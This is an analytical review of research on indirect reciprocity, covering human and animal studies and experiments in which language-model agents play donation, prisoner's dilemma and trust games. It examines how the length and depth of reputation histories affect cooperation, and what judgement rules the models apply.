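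Participants in the experiments had neither. They saw raw actions or a count of actions, and had to guess which rule other people were applying. Someone who suspects that others are image scorers has good reason to avoid even a justified refusal, whatever their own view of it. The people who refused the constant refuser and made up for it by giving more to everyone else behaved as if they expected others to be image scorers.

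### Animals that watch others

There are fewer experiments on animals because, as Milinski says, they are much more laborious. Most concern eavesdropping, in which an animal learns about another by watching it deal with a third. Song sparrows, for example, distrust neighbours they have seen being aggressive towards other birds. This doesn't require a notion of reputation for helping, because a neighbour that attacks one bird may attack the watcher next, so caution protects the watcher directly.

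Cleaner fish come closer to the donation game. They eat parasites off larger fish, their "clients", while other clients wait and can watch. Milinski cites a suggestion by the biologist Redouan Bshary that cleaners should change how they treat one client when doing so would influence the bystanders. A cleaner that did this would be managing its reputation in a practical sense. But the watching client would only need to choose the cleaner likely to serve it best, without giving anything up to reward good behaviour. A trace of the cleaner's latest encounter would be enough for that choice.

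In *Image scoring in great apes*, Russell, Call and Dunbar (2008) tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Each ape watched a "nice" person give grapes to a human beggar and a "nasty" person refuse. The ape could not reach the grapes, but shortly afterwards it could approach either person or both. An ape that goes to the nice person has distinguished between two people by how they treated somebody else. But it may just be going where food seems more likely, a preference it could form by associating that person with a successful handover of grapes. Approaching someone is also not the same as giving something up to help them.

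The experiment also could not show whether apes excuse a refusal to give to a selfish beggar, because the apes learned nothing about how the beggar had treated others. To test this, researchers would have to show an animal one beggar who shares and another who refuses to, and then have a different person turn down each beggar. If the animal favored the person who turned down the selfish beggar, it would be taking the beggar's past behavior into account. Researchers have made this comparison with people many times, but the evidence from sparrows, cleaner fish and apes does not include it.

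## Language-model societies given a shorter trace

Language-model agents might excuse a justified refusal more readily than people do, since reading a few lines of extra context takes them little effort. Vallinder and Hughes were the first to let such agents develop their own rules for a donation game over ten generations and test whether seeing more or less of the chain of past gifts made a difference. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

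### Ten generations of donors

Each society had 12 agents running the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In every round the agents met in pairs. One agent in each pair was the donor and decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. Roles alternated for 12 rounds. Each agent was told to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half would survive. Before the first round, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which appeared in its instructions every time it decided how much to give.

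The six agents with the highest average scores then carried their strategies into the next generation. Six new agents read those strategies and their scores, then wrote modified versions. Every agent started again with 10 units. Receiving in the last round is an advantage, so each generation played the game twice, and every agent was a last-round recipient once. Each model had five runs.

Final holdings exaggerate differences in generosity because resources compound. If every donor gives the same share of its resources in every round, the average holding after 12 rounds is as follows.

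| Share given | Average final holding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

*Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with both researchers, gives final averages of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-4o. Going by the table, Claude agents were giving about three quarters of their resources, Gemini agents about half and GPT-4o agents less than a quarter. In the best run for each model, average gifts rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. The models ranked much the same when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the gift.

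Cooperation among Claude agents grew in three of five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that if initial generosity is below some threshold, the agents will end up refusing to give to each other. This is plausible, but with only five runs, the three successful ones would have had the three most generous starts one time in ten even if initial generosity had no effect.

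A generous start is evidently not enough for cooperation to grow. In the best runs, Gemini's first generation gave nearly as much as Claude's. Vallinder told Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4o agents gave far more when he assigned them all a cooperative personality, but he never saw their gifts increase over the generations.

### From three links to one

When a donor met agent A, it saw the share of A's resources that A had last given to B, then B's previous gift to C and C's to D, but none of A's earlier gifts. A longer trace therefore gave the donor more context for A's latest gift but no more examples of A's own behaviour.

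(The design was supposed to keep any two agents from meeting twice, which is impossible over 12 rounds. Since roles alternate, each agent can only ever meet the six agents whose turns as donor fall in the other rounds. This probably matters little, because donors saw no record of their own past encounters. The three gifts in a trace still come from three different agents unless a pair meets in consecutive rounds.)

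Vallinder and Hughes chose this trace as the least information that would let a norm of justified punishment emerge. They report that the models could not use a full history in informal trials. Two links might have been enough, though, because in the chain calculation for simple standing, B's latest action removes most of the doubt about A's refusal.

When the researchers cut the trace to only A's latest gift, cooperation emerged less strongly with Claude and not at all with Gemini. Their supplement plots these runs and others with two links, but the text and captions give no averages, run counts or statistical tests.

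Chance could account for some or all of the effect of shortening the trace. Two of the five Claude runs had already failed with the full trace. If Claude's true success rate is 60% whatever the trace length, another five runs would include two or fewer successes about 32% of the time. Gemini's results had little room to get worse, since its runs with three links often improved for a few generations and then collapsed.

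A separate experiment by Vallinder and Hughes gives more reason for caution. Donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude societies became considerably richer with this option, although their agents used it in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in 7,200. The threat of punishment may have made them more generous, but the result could also come from the extra wording in the prompt or from luck. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, and their societies became poorer.

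### What the evolved rules reward

Vallinder and Hughes suggest two reasons the longer trace might help. It could allow more complex norms, such as one that excuses justified refusals. Or it could give donors more information about how generous the population is, which helps them decide how much to give.

The researchers' preliminary follow-up experiments favour the second explanation. Hughes told Cognitive Revolution that Claude seemed to punish agents who had withheld help from a defector as much as it punished defectors. The researchers have given few details of these experiments, but the strategies printed in their paper also favour this explanation.

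One strategy from Claude's tenth generation starts with a gift of 62%. After that, the share it gives is

0.76 × A's gift + 0.19 × B's gift + 0.05 × C's gift + 19 percentage points,

with a minimum of 28% and a maximum of 89%. If A gave less than 24%, a different formula applies: 47% minus the amount by which A fell short of 24%, but never less than 25%. There are also some small adjustments, which the following figures leave out. They assume that C had given 50%.

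| | B had given 80% | B had given 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A gave B 30% | A receives 60% | A receives 46% |
| A gave B 10% | A receives 33% | A receives 33% |

In the first row, A receives more after being stingy with a generous agent than after being stingy with a stingy one. A norm of justified refusal would reverse this. In the second row, B's behaviour makes no difference. The rule thus ignores context in the cases closest to outright refusal, where an excuse would matter most.

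The rule also gives A no reason to discriminate. A can't change what B gave earlier, and whoever B is, each extra percentage point A gives between 24% and the maximum raises the next gift A receives by 0.76 points. Since gifts double, A gets back about 1.5 units for each unit given if the next donor is as rich as A. This is a graded version of image scoring, in which the first link of the trace is enough to make giving worthwhile.

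The growth in generosity under this rule also doesn't depend on what the links reveal. It comes from the 19 points the rule adds to each gift. The three weights add up to 100%, so if everyone in the chain gave 62%, the next gift is 62% + 19% = 81%, and later gifts soon reach the maximum.

The paper prints two other strategies from Claude's tenth generation. One takes an average with 90% of the weight on A's gift and 10% on B's, then adjusts the result if A's gift differs from this average by more than 10%. If that means 10 percentage points, the condition can never hold, because the difference is only a tenth of the gap between the two gifts, which can't exceed 100 points. Some of the added complexity that Vallinder and Hughes treat as a sign of cultural evolution therefore has no effect on what agents give.

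The other strategy comes closer to recognising context. It puts 85% of the weight on A, adds 8 points if gifts have been rising along the chain and subtracts 8 if they have been falling. If A gave 30%, A receives about 35% when C gave 5% and B gave 10%, but about 30% when C gave 90% and B gave 80%. A modest gift therefore earns slightly more when it follows smaller gifts than when it follows larger ones. But a refusal can't be the end of a rising series, so it never earns the bonus, and refusing a defector still hurts A.

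The extra links may still have been useful. A donor can learn from B's and C's gifts what other agents are giving, even without using them to judge A. If gifts vary independently, the average of three gifts estimates the population average with a standard error about 42% smaller than that of a single gift. This would help a donor trying to match how much others typically give.

### Controls for the trace experiment

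Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping A's latest gift in the trace and changing what accompanies it.

| Shown with A's latest gift | Expected if donors use context to judge A | Expected if donors want to know what people usually give |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Least cooperation | Least cooperation |
| B's and C's gifts, as in the original | Most cooperation | Much more cooperation |
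| B's gift only | Almost as much as the original | Somewhat less than the original |
| Gifts by two unrelated agents (a shuffled chain) | No more than with A's gift alone | About as much as the original |
| The population's average gift | No more than with A's gift alone | At least as much as the original |
| A's two previous gifts | Little more than with A's gift alone | Little more than with A's gift alone |

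The last condition, which shows donors several of A's own gifts, tests a possibility that the original experiment could not address. If cooperation rises, donors may have needed a larger sample of A's behaviour rather than any context.

The instructions should describe each trace truthfully and at similar length. The original instructions explained the chain with a worked example, so cutting the trace presumably meant changing them too, and agents may have written different strategies as a result. Researchers should also hide how much the recipient owns, which donors in the original experiment could see. An agent that gives little away tends to own more than its peers, so donors can use wealth to guess at behaviour that the trace leaves out.

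Researchers would need about 25 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 60% to 20%, so five would not be enough. All six conditions would cost about $1,500 at the $10.21 that Vallinder and Hughes paid for each Claude run.

Researchers could test judgement directly, with even less effort, by showing an agent a series of recipients who had all given B the same small amount and varying only what B had given before. An agent that recognises justified refusals should give the recipient more when B had been stingy, whereas the rule with the 76% weight gives less or the same.

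### Selection or rewriting

Gifts could also rise because of how models rewrite strategies. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make strategies slightly more generous when it rewrites them, gifts will grow over the generations even if generous agents earn no more than others.

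The evidence that selection favoured generosity is weak. In Claude's best run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six of nine generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Random selection would produce six or more such generations about a quarter of the time, and the researchers picked this run because it performed best.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for such a bias. In the study, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced the prompts of agents that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each output token, it fell from 37% to 10%.

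A neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and new agents using rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents' prompts replaced them. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy, so rewriting alone may have a substantial effect.

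A neutral donation game would choose survivors at random and hide their scores from new agents. If gifts still rose as much, selection would not be the reason. This game would be worth running at each trace length, because a longer trace gives the model more quantities to base bonuses on, and a bias in rewriting could then be mistaken for an effect of second-order information.

### The hidden last round

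Another objection is that self-interested players should refuse to cooperate throughout a game with a known last round, as Zhu and colleagues prove. Vallinder and Hughes avoided this problem by not telling agents how long the game would last. The agents seem not to have known, since one of the printed Claude strategies calls for a change after round 15, although the game ended after round 12.

Selection could still favor a strategy that stops giving in round 12, even if no agent knows when the game ends, because that strategy would earn more. Ten generations may be too few for this to happen. A random stopping point would remove the problem and be closer to the theory, in which players weigh a refusal against the chance of another round.

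### Rising gifts and norms

Even if selection did make Claude agents more generous, the strategy with the 76% weight would not last long as a norm, because an agent can gain by giving less than it prescribes. Suppose every agent follows it and gives the maximum of 89%. An agent that then cuts its own gifts to 64% does better than the others, because it still receives 0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89%.

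An outright defector would do worse, receiving only 25%. Vallinder told Cognitive Revolution that he had not tried adding one or two GPT-4o agents to an established Claude society, but he expected they would not thrive. He had tried starting with four agents of each model and adding two of each in every later generation. Scores were only slightly higher than with GPT-4o alone, and they declined a little over time. He thought the GPT-4o agents did well at first by exploiting the others, which then became less generous. Claude's cooperation evidently depended on the presence of other Claude agents, at least while its strategies were still developing.

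Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a norm exists, because imitation, strategic calculation and shared expectations can all produce the same level of cooperation. They had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, and tested four small models in five conditions, with ten runs of each. In some conditions, agents privately reported after each round how much they thought others typically contribute and how much they thought was socially acceptable. The conditions also differed in whether agents discussed contributions beforehand and whether they formed groups based on their ratings of one another.

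In groups that talked but did not choose their members, agents came to share expectations. The standard deviation of their views about typical contributions fell from 0.85 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation of their views about acceptable contributions fell from 1.01 to 0.32. Agents that contributed less than their own standard tended to contribute more in the next round, although this was not clear for GPT-4o-mini.

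However, the measurement itself changed behaviour. Asking agents for reports, which were then included in later prompts, raised contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39 units in all four models. No other part of the design consistently raised contributions. Choosing partners by reputation steered low contributors away from good groups but did little to make them contribute more.

In a donation game, researchers could ask agents how much A should have given B, and keep the answers out of later prompts. If agents said A should have given less because B was stingy, but still penalised A for giving less, they would resemble the people who rated a justified refusal as neutral and then withheld help. If agents ignored B's past behaviour when answering, a longer trace would be unlikely to produce a norm of justified refusal.

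### Later models

Later experiments suggest that the ranking of Claude, Gemini and GPT was not permanent. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12. When the three types started out equally common and moves had no random errors, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies had the highest win rate, 70%, although GPT-4o had come last in the donation game. When two thirds of the population started out aggressive and 10% of moves flipped at random, aggressive strategies won most often with every model.

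These players met the same partner for 1,000 rounds, so they could reward and punish each other directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that option by having agents play in groups and showing them only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. As simulated users copied whichever model and attitude earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs. Agents had no reputations, so the experiment does not show whether a trace would have helped.

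Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may also treat a trace differently. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family tested, and groups of GPT-4o agents earned more than groups of the reasoning model o1. GPT-4o, the more generous model in that comparison, was the least generous in the donation game. Zhu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated more in line with their incentives, while chat models often cooperated too much.

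*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a game in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, so a partner's reputation should make no difference. Reasoning models cooperated in every round, but non-reasoning models often didn't, and they reacted to the partner's reputation. The agents in the original trace experiment may also have responded to B's and C's gifts without a strategic reason.

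Hughes told Cognitive Revolution that he would like to see whether reasoning models can work out the difference between just and unjust punishment. None of these later experiments repeats the cut in the trace from three links to one. The closest comparison is by Tewolde and colleagues, who found that newer models cooperated slightly less when they saw the deeper record.

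## Language-model agents shown longer and deeper histories

In CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, most of the gap between the simpler and the deeper record comes from one of the four games.

### What the agents played and saw

The researchers used four games and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points. In the two reputation conditions, the models played in a mixed population and met random co-players each round.

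- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. This is a two-way donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, plus 1 point for everyone.
- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool, as in Wei and colleagues' study, with a multiplier of 1.5.
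- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2. Undercutting by one step therefore pays until both are at 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

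Agents stated a probability for each action, and the program drew one action and recorded it. An agent that cooperates with 80% probability therefore has a fully cooperative three-round record only about half the time.

According to the prompt, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. In practice, the researchers ran a fixed 15 rounds and gave each round's payoffs 0.8 times the weight of the previous round's.

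In the simpler condition, agents saw their co-player's encounters from the last three rounds. In the deeper one, they also saw what the other agents in those encounters had done beforehand, again going back no more than three rounds. The deeper condition's prompt lists each encounter on a line with both agents' numbers, actions and points. The other agent's earlier encounters are indented underneath, and the nesting continues until the three rounds run out. The simpler prompt presumably has the same lines without the indented ones.

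In a two-player game, the deeper record shows up to seven encounters for the co-player instead of three. Agents also see their own history in the same format, so the total is up to 14 lines instead of 6. By the same pattern, the three-player game would need up to 39 lines instead of 9.

The simpler record already contains more than first-order information, because each line shows what both sides did, much like the joint records that Clark and colleagues studied. The experiment therefore compares less context with more, and has no condition that shows only the partner's own actions.

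### Scores in the four games

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Game | One encounter, no record | Co-player's own encounters | Deeper history | Same co-player every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
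| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Agents cooperated more with either kind of record than in a single anonymous encounter. But agents in the first column also had no later rounds to consider, and no condition combined changing co-players with an empty record. The rise from 0.07 to 0.32 is therefore the joint effect of having a record and expecting later rounds.

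The averages for the two reputation conditions have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.10. These mostly reflect differences between the games, which affect both conditions alike, so comparing the conditions within each game is better. Agents with the simpler record did better in all four games. If depth made no difference, the same condition would do better in all four one time in eight.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every setting three times. With so few repetitions, a difference usually has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to be statistically significant. The gap is 3.3 standard errors in the trust game and 4.3 in the public goods game, but only about 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and less in the traveler's dilemma. The trust game accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall gap. All six models earned less in that game with the deeper history, but they played one another, so their results aren't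 independent.

The trust game might be the most sensitive because of its payoffs. An investor gets 10 from a partner who shares and only 6 by withholding the money, so the only reason to withhold is doubt about the partner. A deeper record may well create doubt because it covers more encounters, and any of them could include a defection. If 10% of encounters include one, a record of three encounters shows at least one defection 27% of the time, and a record of seven different encounters does so 52% of the time. An agent that cooperates only when it sees no defections would then defect about twice as often with the longer record, even though its partners were no worse.

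Tewolde and colleagues use this strategy in their proof for limited histories, where it does no harm because nobody defects. Some real models defect from the start, so among them the strategy would punish agents for what their partners' partners did. It is a guess that the models reasoned this way, but researchers could check it by counting the defections in each prompt.

### Two, three and four rounds of history

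The researchers also varied the number of rounds shown to agents in the prisoner's dilemma. Given the game's payoffs, an average payoff of 1.41 means that agents cooperated 41% of the time, with early rounds weighted more heavily.

| Rounds of history | Co-player's own encounters | Deeper history |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

The deeper history was slightly ahead at two rounds, slightly behind at three and level at four. None of these gaps is much larger than one standard error. It would take about 35 repetitions of each setting to reliably detect a true difference of 0.05.

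Tewolde and colleagues also tried a 70% and a 90% chance of another round, with three rounds of history. The simpler record scored higher at 70% (1.54 against 1.47), and the deeper one scored higher at 90% (1.41 against 1.32). Averaged over all five settings, the simpler record scored 1.436 and the deeper one 1.437, so there is no sign that depth helps or hurts in the prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence that a longer window does harm is a little stronger. With the deeper history, the score drops by 3.1 standard errors from two rounds to three. But it recovers somewhat at four rounds, and individual models' scores vary erratically. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, for example, earned 1.89, 1.09 and 1.80 at two, three and four rounds. It's hard to think of an effect of memory that would produce this pattern. A chance defection that spreads from early in a run seems more likely.

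Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may not handle long histories well. They cite *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports that longer recall makes language-model agents less inclined to cooperate. In CoopEval, the number of past rounds shown made no clear difference when the same two agents kept meeting, so length alone is not always a problem.

The scoring also makes the effect of any record look smaller than it is. In the first round, nobody has a past. In the second, each co-player has had one encounter, with someone who had no past either, so agents see the same information in both conditions. With an 80% chance of continuing, these two rounds make up 37% of the score. Windows of two and three rounds differ only from the fourth round on, and those later rounds make up about half of the score.

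The same weighting may explain a result that Tewolde and colleagues call counterintuitive. In theory, agents should cooperate more when another round is more likely, but with the simpler record their scores fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The first round counts for about 30% of the score when that chance is 70%, and little more than 10% when it is 90%. If agents cooperate more in early rounds than in later ones, the score falls as the chance rises, even if no agent behaves differently.

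### Past cooperators and agents without a record

Agents seem to have started out more cooperative. In the reputation conditions, they cooperated less with a co-player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. When the co-player had defected in the previous round, the agents defected 80% to 100% of the time.

A clean record thus appears to be worth less than no record, which would reward agents for starting again under a new name. But this difference may reflect timing, because agents lacked a history only in the first round, when everyone was new. By the time an agent had a record of cooperation to show, its co-players had also played, and some had lost points to a defector. Researchers would have to introduce a newcomer in the middle of a game to learn how models treat one.

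First-round behaviour also varied by game. Except for the two Gemini versions, models free-rode or undercut their co-players between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Later agents therefore had little good conduct to reward, which probably explains why neither kind of record helped in the traveler's dilemma.

The figure for past defectors combines agents who defected against a cooperator with those who defected against another defector. Because the rates are between 80% and 100%, models could have excused few justified defections. The logs contain the joint outcomes, so this could be tested directly without a new experiment.

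Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasoning that agents wrote before each decision. In the reputation conditions, agents mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended or would do in 58% of their explanations. Agents who kept meeting the same co-players occasionally wrote that they were rewarding or punishing someone in kind, but agents whose co-players changed did not.

### Responding to a stranger's score

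Language models can respond to a reputation without any deeper context. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five small open models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model saw a stranger's image score, from −5 to +5, and a short history that matched the score.

The three reasoning models were 53 percentage points more likely to cooperate with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without an extended reasoning step, the difference was 37 points. When no reputation was shown, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the others 20%.

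In half the trials, the model was told that its choice would go on its own public record, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous. The public record raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among the others. In the anonymous trials, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when the choice is anonymous.

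In an anonymous single round, defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the stranger's score. The models' sensitivity to scores therefore looks more like a habit than a calculation about later rewards. Because the histories followed image scoring, the experiment can't show whether a model would excuse a justified defection.

A label with no history behind it can also influence models strongly. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, models learned whether a questionnaire had found their partner cooperative or competitive before playing 20 rounds with that partner. The label's effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude 3.5, 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.02 for people. Claude and Gemini were better than GPT-4o at revising their first impression once they saw how the partner behaved.

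### What agents learn from a group's history

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) studied how models combine an individual's record with the conduct of everyone else. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. The agents then made separate one-off decisions, in which they could also keep points for themselves. The main experiment covered 15 OpenAI models, and Chen repeated the most important tests on three Claude models.

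Earlier experiments found that a group name alone makes models favour their own group, but the agents lost nothing by giving points away. Chen found the same effect in that version of the task. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, agents gave their own group 6.2 more points out of ten than the other group. When agents could keep the points, the difference fell to 1.8. Ten rounds of history then increased the difference by 3.8 points.

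Chen showed models 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds of history and found that the amount mattered up to a point. Two versions of GPT-5.6 reached their full level of favouritism after two rounds and several other models after five, while GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 were still changing at 10 to 20. Three models split points about evenly however much history they saw.

History also made agents more generous overall. Without it, they kept 3.4 to 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, but 13 of the 15 models kept 2.8 or less when they had it. This fits Vallinder and Hughes's second explanation for their longer trace, that donors can learn from it how much others usually give.

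To see what agents take from a history, Chen wrote some histories by hand. When everyone in the history had split points evenly, favouritism nearly vanished. When an agent's own group had favoured the other group, agents from all 15 models did the same. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen and had no fixed loyalty to their group.

In live games, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. This pattern was apparently self-fulfilling, since the model began with even splits and then saw everyone else make them too. Given a written history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own side by 5.6 points. The effect was 5.0 points when the history showed only what others had done, and 0.2 points when it showed only the agent's own choices.

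An individual's record could outweigh the group's. In one written history, each group favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent and one outsider had always been generous. When group names were hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy member. When the names were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to slightly favouring the stingy member.

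When Chen gave familiar peers new aliases and hid their groups, favouritism disappeared in 14 of the 15 models. An agent can't use a record unless it can connect it to the peer it is dealing with. When the group name was visible, agents judged strangers by what their group had done, so a group label can substitute for a missing individual record.

Newcomers did badly in a version with three groups whose members could move between them. Of the 15 models, 11 gave about 9 points to an established member of their group and about 1 to someone who had just joined. CoopEval seems to show the opposite, but nobody there had a record yet, whereas these newcomers were competing with someone whose good conduct was on record.

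Most of the information Chen's agents had came from their own interactions. Each log listed the gifts an agent had made and received, along with what the other recipient got. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about conformity than about indirect reciprocity, and it didn't test whether agents excuse another agent for giving little to a defector.

### Why a longer record helped in one experiment and not in the other

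Cooperation dropped after Vallinder and Hughes shortened their trace, but CoopEval found no benefit from deeper histories. Both results come from few runs, so chance could explain part of the disagreement. The experiments also differ in many other ways.

| | Vallinder and Hughes | Tewolde and colleagues | Has anyone tested whether this explains the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter record | One gift, with no context | Three encounters, with both sides' actions | No |
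| Longer record | A chain of three gifts, usually by three different agents | Up to seven encounters, in branches | Partly, with two to four rounds in one game |
| Selection | Ten generations | None in the reputation conditions | No |
| Population | One model at a time | Six models together | No |
| Choices | Any share of the donor's resources | Cooperate or defect, except in the traveler's dilemma | No |
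| Presentation | A sentence about each gift | Indented lines with agent numbers and points | No, but Chen found that wording can matter |

The first row may be enough to reconcile the results. The shorter trace in the donation game was a single number, which didn't show whether the partner was usually generous or what was normal in that society. The shorter record in CoopEval already had three examples of the partner's behaviour, each with some context. A little more information could therefore help in the donation game but only add clutter in CoopEval, which would mean that the first few entries of a trace are the useful ones.

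Selection could also matter a great deal. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, the score for repeated play with the same partner rose from 0.59 to 0.99. They couldn't run this simulation for the reputation conditions, because an agent's earnings there depend on the whole population rather than on one pairing of models. With selection, agents using the deeper record might have overtaken the others. But it also isn't clear that selection drove the results in the donation game.

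Mixing models probably lowers cooperation whatever the record contains. Tewolde and colleagues point out that when co-players keep changing, a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions. Chen's finding about conformity also suggests that donors copy the behavior they see. A longer record could then help in the experiment with generous Claude agents, where it shows donors more generosity, and do harm in the experiment with a mixed population and many defectors, where it shows them more defection.

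The results by game don't fit this idea neatly, since the deeper history lowered scores most in the trust game, where agents cooperated most. As a proportion, though, scores fell slightly more in the public goods game (about 41%) than in the trust game (about 36%). A simple test of the idea would be to run CoopEval's two reputation conditions with six copies of the same model.

There is less evidence that the difference between graded and all-or-nothing choices matters. It could matter because a chain of percentages gives a donor an amount to match, which a list of cooperations and defections doesn't. The traveler's dilemma, with its four price levels, might have tested this, but agents in both conditions almost always chose low prices.

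How histories are presented deserves more attention. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the harm may come from how they wrote the deeper history rather than from the information in it. Chen tested four wordings of the same task. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose cut the effect of history from 3.8 points to about zero with GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 with GPT-4o. With the nine stronger models, the effect was at least 2 points under every wording. The original trace experiment used models of GPT-4o's generation, so wording could have produced some of its result too.

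The most useful next experiment would test current models in the donation game with the original one-link and three-link traces, in single-model and mixed societies, with and without selection. Two further conditions could present the three links as a sentence or as an indented list. So far, the evidence from language models supports showing agents a few of their partner's recent actions, but it does not show that agents make good use of the deeper links behind those actions.

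## The judgement rules that AI agents apply or learn

The deeper links in a trace matter only if the agent reading them has a rule that takes them into account. Researchers can look for such a rule without simulating a whole society. They can tell a language model how a donor treated a recipient and what the model previously thought of the recipient, then ask it whether the donor is good or bad.

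### Verdicts from 21 language models

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, measured the assessment rules of 21 models with 43,200 prompts. Each prompt named two people, told the model that it had earlier thought the recipient good or bad, and said whether the donor had helped. The model had to answer "good" or "bad". Five wordings, 240 pairs of names and nine versions of the request, ranging from one with no details to one from someone who needs money to eat, gave 10,800 prompts for each of the four cases that an assessment rule has to cover. The share of "good" answers in each case describes the model's rule, so that rule can fall between the pure rules of the theory.

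The table shows how often some of the models approved of the donor in three of the cases. When the donor helped a good recipient, each of these models approved at least 96% of the time.

| Model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% |
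| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% |

The models largely agreed on how to judge donors paired with good recipients. The only major exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of 85% of donors who refused to help a good recipient, so its judgements hardly depended on what the donor had done.

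The models disagreed much more about bad recipients. Fifteen of the 21 approved of helping a bad recipient more than 95% of the time, but approval of refusing to help one ranged from 1% to over 80%. Most of the rules therefore lie between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B lean towards shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to stern judging.

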